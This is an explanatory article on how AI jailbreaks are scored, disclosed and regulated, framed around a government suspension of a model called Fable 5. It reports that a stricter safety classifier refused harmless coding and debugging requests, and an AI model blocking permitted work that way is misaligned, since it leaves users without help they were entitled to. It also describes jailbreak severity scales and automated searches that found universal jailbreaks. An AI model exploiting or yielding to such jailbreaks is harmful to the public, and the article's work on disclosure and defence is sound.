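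The order also gives developers a reason to make their classifiers stricter. If a developer expects to lose 1,000 times as much from missing a harmful request as from blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is about a 0.1% chance of harm. If the risk of a suspension doubles the expected loss from each miss, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, and the classifier blocks more harmless requests even though requests are no more dangerous to the public. Anthropic's new classifier did flag more harmless requests, especially during routine coding and debugging.

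### How severe is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon technique was. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain)
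- how many kinds of target or attack it works for (breadth)
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack (ease of weaponization)
- how easily an attacker could obtain it (discoverability)

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents jailbreaks several times as serious as those one level below. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start to deploy countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

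A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion, for example when it has no quick fix or when the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but can't lower it. This rule stops a company from talking down an embarrassing total afterwards, though the company can still give low scores in the first place.

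Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the example assumes that no other tool could find it then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

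In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Anthropic is a founding member, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* contains no confirmation that the company helped write it. The forum scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it.

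In a hypothetical case, a professional tester uses an expensive automated search to find a jailbreak. Adding it before a request gets the model to find software flaws or write malware as well as it could without safeguards. Even a beginner can use the jailbreak, and the model then does the work by itself.

| Component | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | This jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | As capable as the model without safeguards | 3 |
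| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

If the four scores are added together, the jailbreak gets 9 out of 12. If the tester then posts it online, its score for ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 12, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. The forum turns the scores into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits that rating in both directions, so a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use still gets a low rating if it gives attackers no new capabilities.

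Kumari reports that the forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks. The forum set December 21, 2026, as the deadline for comments and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were sound, the Amazon technique would have no capability gain and would rank at the bottom of both scales. Anthropic drafted its scale within weeks of that dispute, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it designed the scale to support its position. But considering capability gain makes sense, since a jailbreak does less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

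The principle also lets a company benefit from its competitors' poor safeguards. If attackers can easily get something from a jailbroken Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that gets the same thing from Fable 5 has no capability gain. Developers of leading models could each cite the others' weaknesses as a reason to delay a fix. The forum says that developers should still deal with jailbreaks that score zero through their usual policies and security practices, but each company decides how urgently to do so.

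Both scales cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar standards for other catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons. A moving baseline may be harder to apply to those risks, because testing whether a model's instructions for a weapon are better than existing ones could itself be dangerous.

### What happens to people who report jailbreaks

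A researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any specific way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties that pay people who find flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades their reports by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

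Secrecy is sensible before a fix, because anyone who reads about a working weapons jailbreak could use it. The case for secrecy is much weaker after the fix. A permanent ban on publishing keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond. It may also stop the researcher from warning other developers, whose models could well have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer the older custom in software security, in which a researcher waits a few months for a fix and may then publish.

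Some skilled people may stay away from bounty programs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the reaction on the forum Hacker News was critical, and one user who was interested in the work called the confidentiality agreement "a lot to ask". Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it on the black market.

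Anthropic's rules for Fable 5's cyber safeguards are much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without a confidentiality agreement. Submitters aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure, not greater cyber risks. Anthropic set it up just after the suspension, when the company badly needed to show that it took reports seriously.

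Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools in its products, which let a user click thumbs-down and mark an answer as unsafe, but not explain the method behind it. The user gets no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

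In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. FAR.AI does better because it has contacts at the companies, but Gleave says the companies still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone whether and when to act.

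Developers may also avoid acknowledging a jailbreak report because they fear being sued. A written record that a developer knew of a risk could later help someone show that it was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have warned about this since 2024, but they don't cite a case in which a developer ignored a jailbreak for this reason. Poor organisation would explain a failure to respond just as well.

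The Fable 5 order could further discourage researchers and developers from reporting weaknesses. Amazon's researchers described a weakness that Anthropic considers minor, and a few days later nobody could use the model. Researchers who find a minor weakness in a partner's product may now hesitate to write it down. A developer that expects each report to put its product at risk also has less reason to invite outside testing. Jailbreaks would stay open longer if fewer were reported.

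So far, the visible effect on Anthropic has been the opposite. Besides opening the HackerOne programme, Anthropic promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments should help, but Anthropic made them while announcing the return of its models, when it had strong reason to please the government.

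Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify the government and every affected developer at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs, after which researchers could publish their findings and receive a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer had taken. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but developers still don't have to take part. FAR.AI is paid to test models, so Gleave knows the problem well and might also gain from a system that needs more testers.

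Some developers already exchange jailbreaks in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This could help several companies fix the same weakness at once, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking the members to publish how much they use the arrangement.

### Public scores

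Independent testers can also shame a developer into action by publishing how its models perform. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks. The company also runs private tests for AI developers, so it may have a motive to go easy on its clients. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full control of the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

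Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes its results but keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. For chemical weapons, the tracker reports that the chance of a model's safeguards failing within one attempt is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, those chances would rise to 13% and 44% after ten attempts, so a low single-attempt rate shouldn't reassure a company much.

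Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for people choosing a model. The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a developer can't get a good score by refusing everything. It also tests refusals against common jailbreak techniques. A developer could train its model against those techniques and rise in the ranking without making the model much harder for an expert to break.

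### Staff, customers and competitors

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from various teams, which presumably had to do without them. Monitoring reports around the clock is also expensive. Keeping even one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays or illness. Anthropic has also promised the government dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, and a much smaller developer would struggle to commit the same resources.

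Testing can also delay a launch. Anthropic now offers the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials can test the safeguards before a broad release. Developers can compromise by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected partners before offering Fable to everyone. The developer can then earn money and learn from real use while it improves the safeguards. But partners chosen because they are trustworthy have little reason to attack the model, so many jailbreaks will appear only after the public release.

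When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic had financial reasons both to keep selling the model and to withdraw it. Bove cites a report in Politico that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. Withdrawing it would have cost sales and disappointed customers. But Anthropic had recently filed paperwork to list its shares and was trying to go public before OpenAI, and investors might not want shares in a company whose main product the government could switch off.

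The suspension also caused trouble for companies that had built Fable 5 into their products or internal tools. Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every system that could still send requests to the model, including any that automatically used Anthropic's latest release. Switching models may require new tests and a review of promises to customers. After one suspension, a company may keep a second supplier ready, which would also make it easier to leave Anthropic over something less serious, such as too many refusals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists the rejection of harmless programming tasks among its main points.

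Attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes an automated search that ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Without human guidance, the search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers move to a less protected model, strict safeguards may drive away Anthropic's customers and protect the public less than they would if every developer had them.

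The government's order did little to change this. It applied to a model with unusually strong safeguards, presumably because that model was also unusually capable. Prioritising capable models may be reasonable for national security, but it gives developers of less capable models little reason to improve their defences.

### What the law requires

The EU and California both regulate how developers manage severe risks, but neither sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test them against adversarial attacks, document the tests and reduce any systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay.

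The EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) explains how a company can meet these duties and adds deadlines for the first report of an incident. A company has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

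Both laws define incidents mostly in terms of harm that has already happened. If a researcher demonstrates a universal jailbreak and nobody misuses it, the developer would not normally have to report it as an incident. Authorities may therefore not learn of the weakness while there is still time to prevent harm.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either, and doesn't believe following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Meeting the legal requirements and keeping a model safe are therefore separate problems for developers.

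The Californian approach also depends on what each company promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 20 companies had joined an international commitment to publish safety policies, and 12 had published one by December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account, and ask what the companies have committed to. A company is less likely to break a vague promise than a precise one, so the threat of a penalty may encourage it to promise less.

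Fable 5 went offline because of export controls, not either of these safety laws. Anthropic has since called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases. Such rules would help Anthropic commercially, because its competitors would have to pay for safeguards it has already built. They would also leave attackers with fewer poorly protected models, though people would still have the open models they had already downloaded.
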